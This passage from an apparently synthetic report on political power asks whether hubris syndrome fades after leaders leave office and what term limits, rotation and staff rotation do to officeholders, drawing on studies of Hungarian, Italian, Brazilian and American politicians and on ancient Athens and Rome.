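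Treating the loser kindly does not reliably help. Marr, Lemay and Park, in *Conflicted About Coworkers*, asked working adults each week about their status and their work. Losing status reduced people's engagement with their work more when their colleagues were supportive. Further experiments suggested that this was because people who lost status in a supportive group came to have mixed feelings about colleagues they had trusted, which left them anxious and hurt. A designer who tries to soften a defeat with friendly reassurance might therefore also give the loser a grievance.

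### Predicting one person's reaction

Someone designing defeats could use these findings to predict a little about a large group, but much less about any one member. Geniole and colleagues put the correlation between a person's testosterone readings before and after a contest at 0.76. If that is right, and if winners' and losers' changes follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen winner would show a larger rise than a randomly chosen loser about 58 times in 100. For rigged contests the figure would be about 51, which is close to chance. The tennis result is stronger, but the loser of a close tie-break still won the next set nearly four times in ten.

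Mehta and Josephs's measure separates people who want a rematch from those who don't, but it requires a saliva sample taken after the loss, when the designer has already caused whatever reaction there will be. Ordinary testosterone levels can be measured beforehand. In the women's experiment, high levels predicted avoidance after defeat, but that result doesn't show whether the women looked for a different contest.

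A questionnaire on dominance motivation looks like the best advance warning available. A designer should expect a leader who scores high to be more likely to try to sideline rivals when doing so could protect his position. Maner and Case stress, however, that the scores run along a scale and do not sort people into types. People who score high on dominance also tend to score high on prestige, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.65, and prestige motivation was associated with the opposite behaviour. This makes it hard to predict what a leader will do if he wants both authority and admiration, as many presumably do. He could also lie on the questionnaire if he knew what it was for.

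## Whether hubris fades after leaders leave office

Owen thinks hubris syndrome usually fades once a leader loses power. The evidence for this comes mostly from a few careers, and of his two best-known cases, one supports his view and the other contradicts it.

### The proposed diagnosis

In 2009, Owen and Davidson proposed 14 signs as criteria for hubris syndrome. Nine overlap with signs of three personality disorders in DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at the time. *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (Bushnell, 2014) marks the other five as unique to hubris syndrome.

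| | Sign, in brief | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the world mainly as a place to exercise power and seek glory | Narcissistic disorder |
| 2 | Tends to do things that will make him look good | Narcissistic disorder |
| 3 | Cares too much about image and presentation | Narcissistic disorder |
| 4 | Talks about his work in a messianic, exalted way | Narcissistic disorder |
| 5 | Treats the nation's or organisation's interests as identical to his own | Unique |
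| 6 | Speaks of himself in the third person or as "we" | Unique |
| 7 | Trusts his own judgement too much and despises advice or criticism | Narcissistic disorder |
| 8 | Believes there is almost nothing he can't personally achieve | Narcissistic disorder |
| 9 | Feels answerable to History or God, not to colleagues or the public | Narcissistic disorder |
| 10 | Is certain that History or God will vindicate him | Unique |
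| 11 | Loses contact with reality, often while becoming isolated | Antisocial disorder |
| 12 | Is restless, reckless and impulsive | Unique |
| 13 | Lets the moral rightness of a plan outweigh its practicality, cost or outcome | Unique |
| 14 | Fails because he is too confident to bother with the details of policy | Histrionic disorder |

A leader qualifies with three signs, at least one of them unique to hubris syndrome. The signs must have appeared while he was in power, and Owen excludes anyone with an existing mental illness or a history of depression. The first sign is close to what this report calls dominance drive, while the seventh and eighth describe an inflated self-estimate. One leader could therefore qualify mainly because he wanted power, and another mainly because he overrated himself.

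In his 2008 article, Owen named four heads of government who had developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair. According to Jarrett's summary, the 2009 paper also included Neville Chamberlain among the British cases and classed Bush as the only definite case among American presidents. It listed Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major among the prime ministers without the syndrome.

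Sorting leaders this way takes a lot of judgement. Owen (2010) argued in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, a lecture to psychiatrists in New York, that Franklin Roosevelt had many hubristic traits but not the syndrome. In 1937, soon after a landslide re-election, Roosevelt asked Congress to enlarge the Supreme Court from nine judges to 15 so that he could appoint six liberals. The Senate rejected the bill by 70 votes to 20, and his mistake was usually blamed on hubris. Owen prefers the writer Jeff Shesol's account, in which ego played a part but Roosevelt had also reasoned his way to the plan, at a time when many Americans agreed that something had to be done about the Court. If informed people can disagree about this more than 70 years later, nobody should be very confident in judging whether a living ex-president has become less hubristic.

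### Reasons to expect hubris to fade

The claim that hubris fades after leaders leave office is partly true by definition. Owen and Davidson call the syndrome "a disorder of the possession of power". The psychiatrist Gerald Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, simplifies their criteria but still requires the person to be in a position of power. Someone who loses power therefore no longer meets the definition, however arrogant he remains. The claim is informative only if the signs themselves also fade.

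In the 2010 lecture, Owen supported this partly by comparing hubris with narcissistic personality disorder, which is less permanent than its name suggests. He cited research in which only 46 to 50 per cent of patients still had the diagnosis at follow-up, while four out of 20 acquired it only later. This shows that adults can become more or less narcissistic, but the patients were presumably not heads of government who had just lost office. If about half of such diagnoses lapse anyway, some former leaders will seem humbler after a few years for reasons unrelated to losing power. Observers are also most likely to call a leader hubristic when he is at his worst, so almost any leader they describe this way will look better later by comparison.

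Owen and Davidson also considered whether the syndrome might resemble conditions that begin under stress and disappear when circumstances change. Russell sees merit in this idea and suggests that a leader's deterioration may be an excessive reaction to serious threats, such as an approaching war or the attacks of 11 September 2001. He compares it to an adjustment disorder. Under DSM-IV, the symptoms of an adjustment disorder should clear within six months of the end of the stress. If hubris works the same way, it might fade when the stress ends, even if the leader stays in power. A wartime leader who leaves office loses the stress and the power on the same day, so his recovery wouldn't show which loss had mattered. A former leader who is still hubristic three years later fits the comparison badly.

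Owen's suggestion about the brain is more speculative. In one study, researchers told 35 people with Parkinson's disease how likely they were to receive a real drug. Those told 75 per cent but given a placebo released dopamine in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, while those told 25 or 50 per cent did not. Owen thinks a powerful person's expectations might have a similar effect. If so, losing office might lower both the expectation of success and the dopamine that goes with it, a little like the proposed effect of forced loss in mice. But the patients were expecting relief from an illness, which is very different from expecting to win a war. Owen calls for studies of dopamine in people who make important decisions.

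Not everyone expects hubris to fade. *Sources of Hubris*, a text in the University of Reading's repository, compares power to trauma, psychiatric illness and chronic pain, and argues that the World Health Organization implies that personality changes with such causes are almost always permanent. This argument may also depend on a definition. The tenth revision of the WHO's disease classification had a category for "enduring personality changes", including those after catastrophe and psychiatric illness. A change that soon faded would not have qualified, so the category isn't evidence of how often such changes last.

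Neither side in this disagreement relies on a systematic follow-up of leaders. Selten, reviewing the case for the diagnosis in 2023, knew of no study that had systematically examined the syndrome's course. He added that the lack of self-criticism often persists, according to anecdotal evidence. *Power and Autistic Traits* states that Owen and Davidson "assume" the syndrome abates.

Selten suggests two ways to study the syndrome. Researchers could follow very successful young politicians and business people who agreed to take part, or a group of experts could follow heads of government who had been in office for more than eight or ten years. To show whether hubris fades, either study would have to continue after the people it followed left their posts.

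Starting with young people would also show what they were like before they had power. In *Psychiatry and politicians – afterword*, his reply to Russell, Owen (2011) accepts that people who acquire the syndrome often had hubristic traits long beforehand. If power exaggerates existing traits, a leader who recovers fully might still be rather arrogant and strongly wish to govern.

### Bush, Blair and Nixon after office

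In the 2010 lecture, Owen said that the failed aftermath of the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq eventually seemed to temper Bush's hubris, which appeared to abate in retirement. Blair, by contrast, remained in denial about how he had behaved before and during the Iraq war, Owen said. After his party forced him out in 2007, Blair seemed intent on rebuilding his legacy, and three years later he seemed just as carried away as he had been in office.

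In *The Hubris Syndrome*, the psychiatrist John Oldham (2019) recalls Owen telling him that Bush seemed to have regained the ability to listen to other people's opinions, and that Blair would want to be "King of the World" if there were such an office. The article needs some care because it also counts Harry Truman and Ronald Reagan among Owen's cases, which does not fit the 2009 paper, but its account of Bush and Blair agrees with the lecture.

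According to Owen, Bush's hubris began to fade before he left the White House, so some of the decline may be due to failure rather than loss of office. Failure can't be enough on its own, because Blair took part in the same wars and, by Owen's account, did not change.

The contrast may also reflect how the two men left office and what they did next. Bush served the two terms the American constitution allowed, whereas Blair's own party pushed him out, which may have left him with more to prove. Blair also became Middle East envoy for the Quartet (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States and Russia) on the day he left Downing Street, while Bush mostly kept out of politics. Blair may have kept more of his hubris, or he may just have had more opportunity to show it.

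Owen is not a neutral observer either. He led a political party, had personal dealings with Blair between 1998 and 2003, and is severe about Bush's and Blair's conduct over Iraq. Russell left Bush and Blair out of his own assessment because he thought it was too early for a historical view. Russell also quotes the psychiatrist Simon Wessely, who asked whether Owen the doctor or Owen the politician has the more telling insights. Another critic, MacSuibhne, argued that leaders who grow out of control are a political problem and that it is a mistake to treat that problem as a disease. Even if MacSuibhne is right that it is not a disease, it still matters whether such leaders change once they have lost power.

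Russell's cases are Lloyd George and Richard Nixon, but he follows Lloyd George only as far as his fall, so Nixon's case seems more promising. Russell finds strong evidence of hubris syndrome in Nixon, especially after his landslide re-election in 1972. Nixon's mental state got worse during his last 18 months in office, as impeachment became more likely. At one point his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the military chiefs not to carry out presidential decisions on military matters without consulting Schlesinger. Nixon resigned in August 1974. By early 1975 his health was improving, and he later regained respect as an elder statesman in foreign affairs.

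This looks like abatement, but Nixon might have felt better simply because the danger had passed. His resignation ended the impeachment, and a month later President Gerald Ford's pardon removed the threat of federal prosecution. Russell also describes him as anxious, depressed, paranoid by temperament and prone to misuse alcohol, so it is hard to know whether hubris or something else improved. Nixon's decline before he resigned fits the experiments on insecure leaders somewhat better than his recovery fits Owen's claim. A leader who can see that he is losing power may be most dangerous shortly before he loses it.

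### A change of character or the loss of a stage

A former leader may seem calmer only because he has less to do. The last sign on Owen and Davidson's list, incompetence through neglect of detail, can appear only in someone with policies to manage, and the thirteenth only in someone with a plan to push through. A man who used to make reckless decisions about war will stop once he no longer has such decisions to make. Selten's stricter version of the diagnosis requires grandiosity together with recklessness, impulsivity, irresponsibility or a lack of planning, so a retired leader could lose the diagnosis while remaining as grandiose as ever.

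Other signs of hubris, such as despising advice and denying past mistakes, don't depend on holding office. If Bush did become more willing to listen, this is better evidence of a change in character than a quiet retirement would be. For the same reason, Selten's anecdotes about self-criticism are stronger evidence against hubris fading than their informality might suggest. A former leader has less to lose by admitting a mistake, so if he still can't admit one, he probably hasn't changed much in that respect.

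The tenth sign, certainty of vindication, is another reason to doubt that losing office lowers a leader's opinion of himself. Someone who believes that History will prove him right can regard an election defeat or a party revolt as other people's mistake and learn nothing about himself from it. Owen and Davidson's evidence on Blair included his remark about Iraq that, for a believer, both God and other people judge such decisions.

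Former leaders' own accounts are of some help because they can describe what outsiders never see, such as whether they miss giving orders or go over old decisions at night. But Russell notes that hubris syndrome impairs insight, so the people with the worst hubris may be the least able to describe it. Former leaders may also want to return to office, or at least to leave a good impression, which could bias their accounts.

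Researchers would learn more by watching a former leader who still has something to run, such as a charity or a negotiation, where colleagues would sometimes overrule him. If he accepted this when he would once have raged or gone round them, his drive or his self-estimate would probably have fallen. If he had only lost the opportunity to behave as he did in office, the old behaviour should return on a smaller scale. Most former leaders face situations like this, but nobody sets them up so that leaders can be compared, and the few colleagues who see what happens may be loyal or bitter.

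### "We" and "I" in the Hungarian parliament

Researchers can count the sixth sign, the royal "we", in transcripts of speeches, even for leaders who would never take part in a study. A 2014 study of British prime ministers by Garrard, Owen and colleagues found that Thatcher and Blair said "we" more often relative to "I" in the periods when they showed other signs of hubris. In *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, Magyari, Pléh and colleagues (2022) looked for the same change in the four men who led Hungary between 1998 and 2018.

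The researchers wanted speech that nobody else had written, so they chose 454 short replies and interventions from parliamentary debates. Hungarian verb endings show who is acting, so speakers usually drop the subject pronoun and tend to include it for emphasis. The researchers therefore counted both pronouns and verb endings. The percentages below show the share of each prime minister's first-person forms that were plural.

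| Prime minister and term | "We" among first-person pronouns | "We" among first-person verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% of 57 | 32% of 379 |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–04 | 31% of 58 | 32% of 436 |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–06 | 23% of 26 | 30% of 210 |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–09 | 54% of 84 | 45% of 317 |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–10 | 38% of 42 | 36% of 228 |
| Viktor Orbán, 2010–14 | 57% of 203 | 46% of 875 |
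| Viktor Orbán, 2014–18 | 54% of 229 | 40% of 954 |

Orbán and Gyurcsány, the only two leaders with more than one term, both said "we" more in their second. For the two combined, the odds of a plural form were about three times as high in the second term for pronouns and about twice as high for verbs. Magyari and colleagues conclude that re-election may generally make leaders more hubristic.

Orbán spent eight years out of the premiership between his first two terms, but his figures can't test whether hubris abates, because they showed little sign of it in his first term. His share of plural verbs in that term was the same as Medgyessy's and close to Gyurcsány's. His share of plural pronouns was higher, but it comes from only 57 pronouns. To test the claim, researchers would need to find a leader whose score was high when he left office and measure it again later.

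The figures suggest that eight years out of office did little to protect Orbán from whatever raised the ratio. His share of plural verbs rose by 14 percentage points between terms, and Gyurcsány's rose by 15 with no gap between terms. If losing power had left Orbán with some lasting modesty, his share might have risen less. But each figure is an average for a whole term, so he might have come back in 2010 speaking much as he had in 2002 and changed within months, or he might have changed during his years in opposition.

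Some of the percentages also depend on very few words. Gyurcsány's 23 per cent is six plural pronouns out of 26. If he had said "we" instead of "I" five more times, his share would have been 42 per cent, the same as Orbán's first. The verbs are a better guide because there are far more of them. Magyari and colleagues also accounted for words from the same speech tending to resemble each other, but they had only two re-elected prime ministers to study, both men.

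In 2010 Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so he returned to office with far more power than he had held before. This might have made him more hubristic or given him more occasion to speak for a large and united party. Gyurcsány's share also rose, though he never had a two-thirds majority, so a majority of that size can't be necessary for a rise. Both men were also older and more experienced in their second terms. Comparing first and second terms can't separate these changes from the effect of re-election.

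"We" also has ordinary uses. A prime minister often means his government or his party, and people of high status generally say "we" more than others do. In May 2010 Orbán spoke of "we, the Hungarians of the 21st century" making a revolution through the election. He might have come to see the nation as an extension of himself, the fifth sign on Owen and Davidson's list, or he might have found that such language appealed to voters. Counting pronouns can't show which explanation is right, and Magyari and colleagues call for closer study of whom politicians mean by "we".

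The study also has no separate measure of how hubristic the four men were on Owen and Davidson's criteria. It relies on a link found in English speakers, largely leaders whom Owen had already judged hubristic. In Orbán's third term, his share of plural verbs fell from 46 to 40 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance, while he kept both his office and his large majority. If this share can fall in a leader who has lost no power, a fall after he leaves office would not by itself show that leaving had humbled him.

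Gyurcsány's later career allows a better test, because his share was high in the term that ended with his resignation in 2009, and he stayed in parliament. Magyari and colleagues made a tentative analysis of his and Orbán's speeches as ordinary members, but left it in a supplement, outside their main argument. Even a large fall in the share would be hard to interpret, since an opposition member no longer speaks for a government. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing former prime ministers with senior opposition members who had never been prime minister.

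### After Orbán's defeat in 2026

Orbán lost power again when the election of April 2026 ended sixteen years of rule by his party, Fidesz, and its ally, despite an electoral system that Priebus (2026) describes as favouring incumbents. This time he leaves after a long rule, and his share of "we" was high for at least part of it. If he speaks in parliament, researchers could compare his unscripted replies there with those he made as prime minister. His public explanations of the defeat might be more revealing, because they would show whether he thinks he made mistakes.

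*We were deceiving ourselves*, by the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36, describes a meeting of Fidesz candidates two days after the vote. Many had sat in parliament for several terms, were surprised to lose their seats and wanted the leadership to explain what had happened. They had evidently overrated their chances. A defeat can correct that kind of error without necessarily making anyone less eager to govern. After Orbán lost in 2002, he led his party in opposition for eight years and came back with a two-thirds majority.

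## What term limits and rotation change in those who hold office

Hungarian voters removed Orbán once enough of them had turned against him, but a term limit removes a leader on a date known in advance, even if he is still winning elections.

Most obviously, a term limit caps the power a leader can accumulate, because each extra year in office lets him appoint more friends and push more rivals aside. It also limits how many elections he can win. If each win raises his opinion of himself, a president limited to two terms should leave with a lower one than he would have had after five wins. He then has to live for a while as an ordinary citizen, under rules that other people make. This might weaken his taste for giving orders, though the careers of former leaders don't settle whether it does.

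A leader who leaves undefeated, however, gets no evidence that he overrated himself, and he may remain sure that he would have won again. He always expected to leave when he did, so he doesn't get the kind of surprise that seemed to make forced losses so effective in mice.

A term limit may also worsen an official's conduct in his last term, when he no longer needs anyone's vote and so has less reason to behave well. This drawback is hard to weigh against the benefit of a shorter stay in power, because the officials who have served longest are usually the ones who can't stand again.

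### Italian mayors and long service

An Italian law of March 1993 limited mayors to two terms in a row, but counted only terms that began after the reform. A mayor who first won office just before the law could serve two more terms, while one who first won just after it could serve only one more. As a result, between 2000 and 2005 some second-term mayors could stand again and others could not.

Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied how these mayors' towns bought public works such as roads and schools. A town engineer set a maximum price and firms bid by offering a discount on it, so a smaller winning discount meant a more expensive project. They had data on 28,058 auctions. Their main comparison used 12,687 auctions from towns where the sitting mayor had run again, and compared towns where he barely won with towns where he barely lost to a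 newcomer. They focused on close elections because luck decides many of them, as it does close tie-breaks in tennis. As a check, they compared mayors who had first won office before and after the 1993 law.

| Effect of one more term | Close elections | 1993 law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | −11.5% | −16.7% |
| Winning discount | −5.7% | −9.9% |
| Largest share of a term's contracts won by one firm | +25.6% | +36.7% |

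In the close-election comparison, taxpayers paid only about €3,400 more for an average project of €540,000. Who got the work changed more, with the most successful firm's share of contracts rising by nearly six percentage points, against an average of 22 per cent. Local firms also seemed to win more often, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences between towns and mayors.

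Each extra term a mayor served added about a month to the delays in completing work. Towns with longer-serving mayors also tended to pay more for standardised goods and services, where quality varies less. Both findings make it less likely that experienced mayors pay more because they have learned which firms do good work.

Coviello and Gagliarducci think the likeliest explanation is collusion, which takes time to set up. In their model, a mayor is either willing to take bribes or not, and this never changes. Each term he meets a firm that may or may not be willing to pay. If one firm in five is willing, a corruptible mayor has a 20 per cent chance of finding a partner in his first term, 36 per cent by the end of his second and 49 per cent by the end of his third. The researchers saw no bribes, so this is an inference, but they found that longer-serving mayors put a single town official in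 charge of more of the auctions.

They take their results to support Andrew Jackson, the American president who favoured rotation because he thought long tenure corrupted officials. The figures show that buying got worse under long-serving mayors, but not that the mayors themselves got worse. In the model that explains the figures, the mayors stay the same.

### Brazilian mayors in their last term

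Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, set out the opposing force as a simple calculation. A corrupt mayor in his first term can steal an amount *r* now and lose the next election, or behave well and win a second term. The second term is worth μ, the amount he can expect to steal then, plus *E*, the satisfaction of holding office, which economists call ego-rents. Because he has to wait for it, he multiplies the total by a discount factor δ, which is less than one. He behaves well when

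*r* ≤ δ(μ + *E*).

If μ is 50, *E* is 30 and δ is 0.9, he will turn down any chance to steal less than 72. In his last term he has no future office to protect, so the right-hand side falls to zero and he takes whatever he can.

In this model, a mayor who loves office more behaves better as long as he can keep it. With *E* at zero, the same mayor would steal anything above 45. So the love of power that worries Owen can restrain a politician if voters can still vote him out. A term limit removes that restraint in the last term, and it has the largest effect on the mayors who cared most about staying. Ferraz and Finan assume that ego-rents exist but did not measure them.

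In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams of 10 to 15 auditors for about a week to examine how they had spent federal money. Brazilian mayors can serve at most two consecutive terms, and Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports on 496 municipalities to compare first-term and second-term mayors. About 7.4 per cent of the audited money showed signs of corruption under second-term mayors, and the share was about 27 per cent lower under first-term mayors.

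Second-term mayors have also won an extra election and had longer to learn how to steal, so the gap between them and first-term mayors might reflect skill or practice. When Ferraz and Finan controlled for other differences between towns and mayors, the gap was 2.7 percentage points. It widened to 4.0 when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and who were presumably about as able. It was 3.8 when they used only first-term mayors who had already held the office before 1997. Comparing close elections gave gaps of 2.8 to 4.7 points, but these estimates were imprecise because they covered only 328 municipalities.

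The auditors also recorded lapses that voters would rarely notice, such as badly stored medicines or missing school attendance records. First-term mayors did no better on these than second-term mayors, as one would expect if they behaved well only where voters might catch them. This is also slight evidence against the idea that a second victory had made the mayors hubristic, because neglect of detail is one of the signs on Owen and Davidson's list. In places with local media or a public prosecutor, the two groups differed little even in corruption.

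The result has varied over time. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used GPT-4 to extract figures from audit reports covering 2003 to 2015. Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor, but the number of corrupt acts and the share of money involved did not differ significantly. The new figures for 2003 and 2004 broadly match the old ones. The gap almost disappeared from 2005 to 2012, then returned from 2013 to 2015.

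Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions may explain part of this. Mayors who won in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those who won in 2000, and the risk then fell for those who won in 2012. Fear of prison gives a mayor a reason to behave in any term, including the last. If this explanation is right, the last-term problem is worst where officials fear only losing elections, and a country can reduce it without giving up term limits.

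Italian mayors did not behave worse in their last term. Their auctions attracted about 10 per cent more bidders than expected from their length of service, and local firms won less often. Coviello and Gagliarducci point out that 46 per cent of these mayors later won another post in the same town, for example as councillors, so they still had voters to please. In Brazil, only 12 per cent of the mayors serving a second term between 2001 and 2004 won the office back in 2008. A limit that allows a return after a break may keep a leader answerable, but may also give him a reason to plot while he is away.

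### American governors and the loss of good leaders

Voters tend to re-elect competent politicians, so leaders in their second term may do better simply because weaker ones were not re-elected. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) separated this selection effect from the effect of facing re-election by comparing American states that allowed governors one term with states that allowed two.

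New governors in one-term and two-term states have the same experience, but only those in two-term states can stand again, so comparing them shows what the prospect of re-election does. A governor in the final term of a two-term state can't stand again, but voters have already chosen to keep him and he has had years to learn the job. Comparing him with a one-term governor, who can't stand again either, shows the value of competence. The researchers made both comparisons for taxes, spending and the interest states paid on their debt, and found that both effects mattered.

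Economists had found that governors taxed and spent more when they could not run again, but adding data up to the mid-1990s weakened and even reversed the effect. Many states had meanwhile moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit. According to Alt and colleagues, more of the governors in their last term were now people whom voters had judged worth reelecting, and their competence hid the damage done by the lack of a reelection incentive.

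A term limit therefore has a second drawback. It removes high-quality officials along with the rest, as the political scientist Anthony Fowler notes in a primer on the research. Because it depends only on time in office, it would apply equally to a leader like Lee Kuan Yew and one like Napoleon.

A term limit might make good and bad politicians easier to tell apart. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm argue that a limit makes office less valuable because politicians have less time in it to look forward to. More bad politicians will therefore follow their own wishes in their first term instead of pretending to be good, and voters will see what they are like while they can still vote them out. The argument assumes that a bad politician's first term is survivable, which is reasonable if the politician controls a state's budget but less so if they control an army.

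### What happens when a new leader takes over

In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet used data on all presidential and parliamentary elections worldwide between 1946 and 2018 to compare countries where the incumbent leader or party narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. Countries where the incumbent lost did better afterwards on several measures of national performance.

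The gains do not appear to come from replacing incumbents who were simply bad at governing. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers report that incumbents who faced a close race only because a worldwide oil shock had hurt the economy performed no differently from other incumbents. The new leaders' personal characteristics did not explain the gains either. In a 2022 version of the work, Marx and colleagues suggest that recently elected leaders try harder because they still have a reputation to make, and report that people saw less corruption after a change in leadership.

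If that is right, the benefit comes from the leader being new, and today's challenger will eventually need replacing too. In an earlier draft, Marx and colleagues also reported larger gains in countries with weaker checks on the executive, where leaders can expand their power most. That would make turnover most useful where it is hardest to arrange, but they left the claim out of the published abstract, so it deserves some caution.

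These results support term limits only indirectly. A term limit guarantees a new person but not a new party, and a successor chosen by the old leader may not want to change much. The study also followed countries, not the leaders they removed, so it can't show whether any of those leaders became less eager to rule.

### Rotation in Athens, Rome and Switzerland

Rotation goes further than a term limit by making terms so short that hardly anyone has time to build a following. Some states have relied on it for centuries.

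In classical Athens, a council of 500 prepared the business of the citizens' assembly. The Athenians chose its members by lot for one year, fifty from each of ten tribes, and nobody could serve more than twice. Each tribe's fifty took charge for a tenth of the year. Every day they drew lots for a chairman, who kept the seals of the state for a night and a day and could never hold the post again. Most other civilian posts also lasted a year, and a man could usually hold each one only once. When he left, auditors went through his accounts and any citizen could bring a complaint, so officials had reason to fear the consequences of misconduct even when they could not serve again.

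Choosing officials by lot may also weaken the loop in a way that elections can't, because a man chosen by lot has beaten nobody and so has little reason to think more highly of himself. This is only a guess about how Athenians felt.

The Athenians exempted their generals from rotation. They elected ten every year and let them stand again as often as they liked, because experience matters in war. Ambitious men therefore became generals. Pericles, the leading politician of his day, is said to have won the post fifteen years running. The assembly deposed and fined him in 430 BC but soon voted him back. Rotation by lot lasted, with brief interruptions, until Macedon defeated Athens in 322 BC, and nobody seems to have turned a seat on the council into personal rule during that time.

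An annual term limits an official's power only if people enforce it. In the 580s BC, before the democracy, Damasias became archon, then Athens' chief annual official, and stayed on for more than a year after his term had ended. His opponents had to drive him out by force.

The Roman Republic gave its highest office to two consuls at a time, for one year, and each could block the other. A former consul had to wait ten years before holding the office again, under a law that tradition dates to 342 BC, and in the second century BC the Romans for a while banned second consulships. They made exceptions in emergencies. When Germanic tribes destroyed several Roman armies, voters made the general Gaius Marius consul for five years in a row, from 104 to 100 BC. He won the war, and ambitious Romans learned from his example that a frightened public would set the rule aside for a successful general.

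Sulla, who seized Rome with an army, reimposed the ten-year interval between consulships around 81 BC. The interval was meant to keep a man from holding too much power for too long, but the Senate or the people could still give a consul an army and a province to govern after his year was over. Julius Caesar was consul in 59 BC and then spent most of the next decade conquering Gaul with an army that grew loyal to him. He wanted to be consul again for 48 BC, which satisfied the ten-year rule, but his enemies demanded that he give up his command before he stood for election. He marched on Rome instead, and within five years he was dictator for life.

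The Swiss system is the only one of the three still in use. Since 1848 a council of seven has governed the country, and each year parliament elects one of its members president. The constitution bars anyone from being president two years in a row, and by custom the members take turns. The president chairs the meetings and represents the country, but still runs a ministry and can't give orders to the other six. No president has used the post to take control of the state.

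The Swiss presidency carries little power, so it is hard to tell how much rotating it restrains the people who hold it. Members of the Federal Council face no term limit, and parliament nearly always re-elects them. Karl Schenk sat on the council for more than thirty years in the nineteenth century and was president six times. Swiss leaders can therefore spend decades in high office without ever being in sole charge. Sharing power may restrain them more than rotating the presidency does.

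In both Athens and Rome, power built up in positions that rotation did not cover. In Rome, military command was the most dangerous of these because it gave the holder control of an army. Anyone designing a rotation system should therefore worry less about the length of the term than about what else the holder can do before, during and after it.

### Moving officials to break up bribery

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts open to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly on students, and published the experiment as a journal article in 2004.

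Each round paired a "firm" with an "official", though the instructions used neither word. The firm could pay a fee of two talers, the experiment's currency, to offer the official a bribe of one to nine talers. If she accepted, she received three times the amount. She then made either an honest decision, which gave each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took three from each of the sixteen other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned and drop out.

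Suppose the firm sends the official a bribe of six talers. If she returns the favour, each of them ends the round with 48, twelve more than without the bribe. If she keeps the money and decides honestly, she ends with 54 and the firm with 28. She gains six talers by cheating the firm, but a firm that meets her again next round will probably stop paying.

Some firms and officials stayed paired for all thirty rounds. In the rotation sessions, the computer matched firms with officials at random each round, and nobody could recognise an earlier partner.

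| | Fixed pairs | Rotation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | −44% |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

Under rotation, firms offered less in bribes, and officials who received an offer were less likely to do the favour. But officials did not clearly refuse bribes more often than before, and many took the money and gave nothing back.

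In later experiments, officials behaved similarly, though the firms' behaviour varied. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries were more likely to cheat the firm when they faced strangers, and German firms responded by bribing less. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

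A defeat is supposed to change what someone thinks of himself or how much he wants to win, whereas rotation only removes the partner he needs. Reuniting an official with a familiar partner makes the old bargain worthwhile again. Rotation should work best on people whose power depends on particular allies they had to cultivate slowly. It should do less to restrain someone who wins people over quickly, as Napoleon did in 1796 with an army he had never led before.

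Rotation also brings in officials who need training and know less about the work, and Abbink's experiment left out these drawbacks. Real administrations also can't match strangers at random every day, so bribery would probably drop less than it did in the laboratory.

### Conduct is not character

None of these studies measured hubris or the dominance drive. Coviello and Gagliarducci looked at bidders, prices, repeat winners and delays. Ferraz and Finan measured misused money, and Alt and colleagues looked at state finances. Marx and colleagues tracked economic performance, human development and the quality of democracy, while Abbink counted bribes and the decisions they bought. Corruption is a poor stand-in for either trait, because a modest official can steal and a hubristic one may never take a bribe.

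Close elections would also be a good way to test whether holding office changes character. Researchers could take Italian mayors who barely won or barely lost another term, find transcripts of town council meetings, and count how often each said "we" and "I", as Magyari and colleagues did in Hungary. They could also give both groups the questionnaire on dominance motivation that Maner and Mead used. If another term raises dominance motivation, the narrow winners should score higher than the narrow losers a few years later. Testing the losers again after several years would show whether being out of office lowers it.

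Even then, the mayors might be the wrong people to study. Half the towns in the Italian data had fewer than about 3,500 inhabitants, and the Brazilian lottery left out the largest cities. Small-town mayors are constrained by councils, budgets and neighbours who know them, unlike the leaders Owen and Davidson had in mind.

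## Losses arranged on purpose in play, sparring and ritual

Neighbours can laugh at a mayor they know, and he loses some dignity but stays in office. Many animals and people arrange mild losses of this kind. A strong rat lets a weaker one up in play, a boxer takes punches in training, and some societies humble a successful hunter or even a king.

The loser in such cases usually keeps his rank and often knows the loss is coming. If forced loss was so effective in mice because it surprised them, a loss that everybody expects should do little to change his estimate of himself, and any restraint would have to come from something else.

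### Play fighting

In a play fight, two animals compete for a small advantage without trying to hurt each other. Rats at play try to nuzzle the nape of the partner's neck, but in a serious fight they bite the flanks and rump, so an observer can tell the two apart by the target. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* (Pellis, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) describes play as competition moderated by cooperation. A rat with the upper hand may give it up, and its partner then becomes the attacker.

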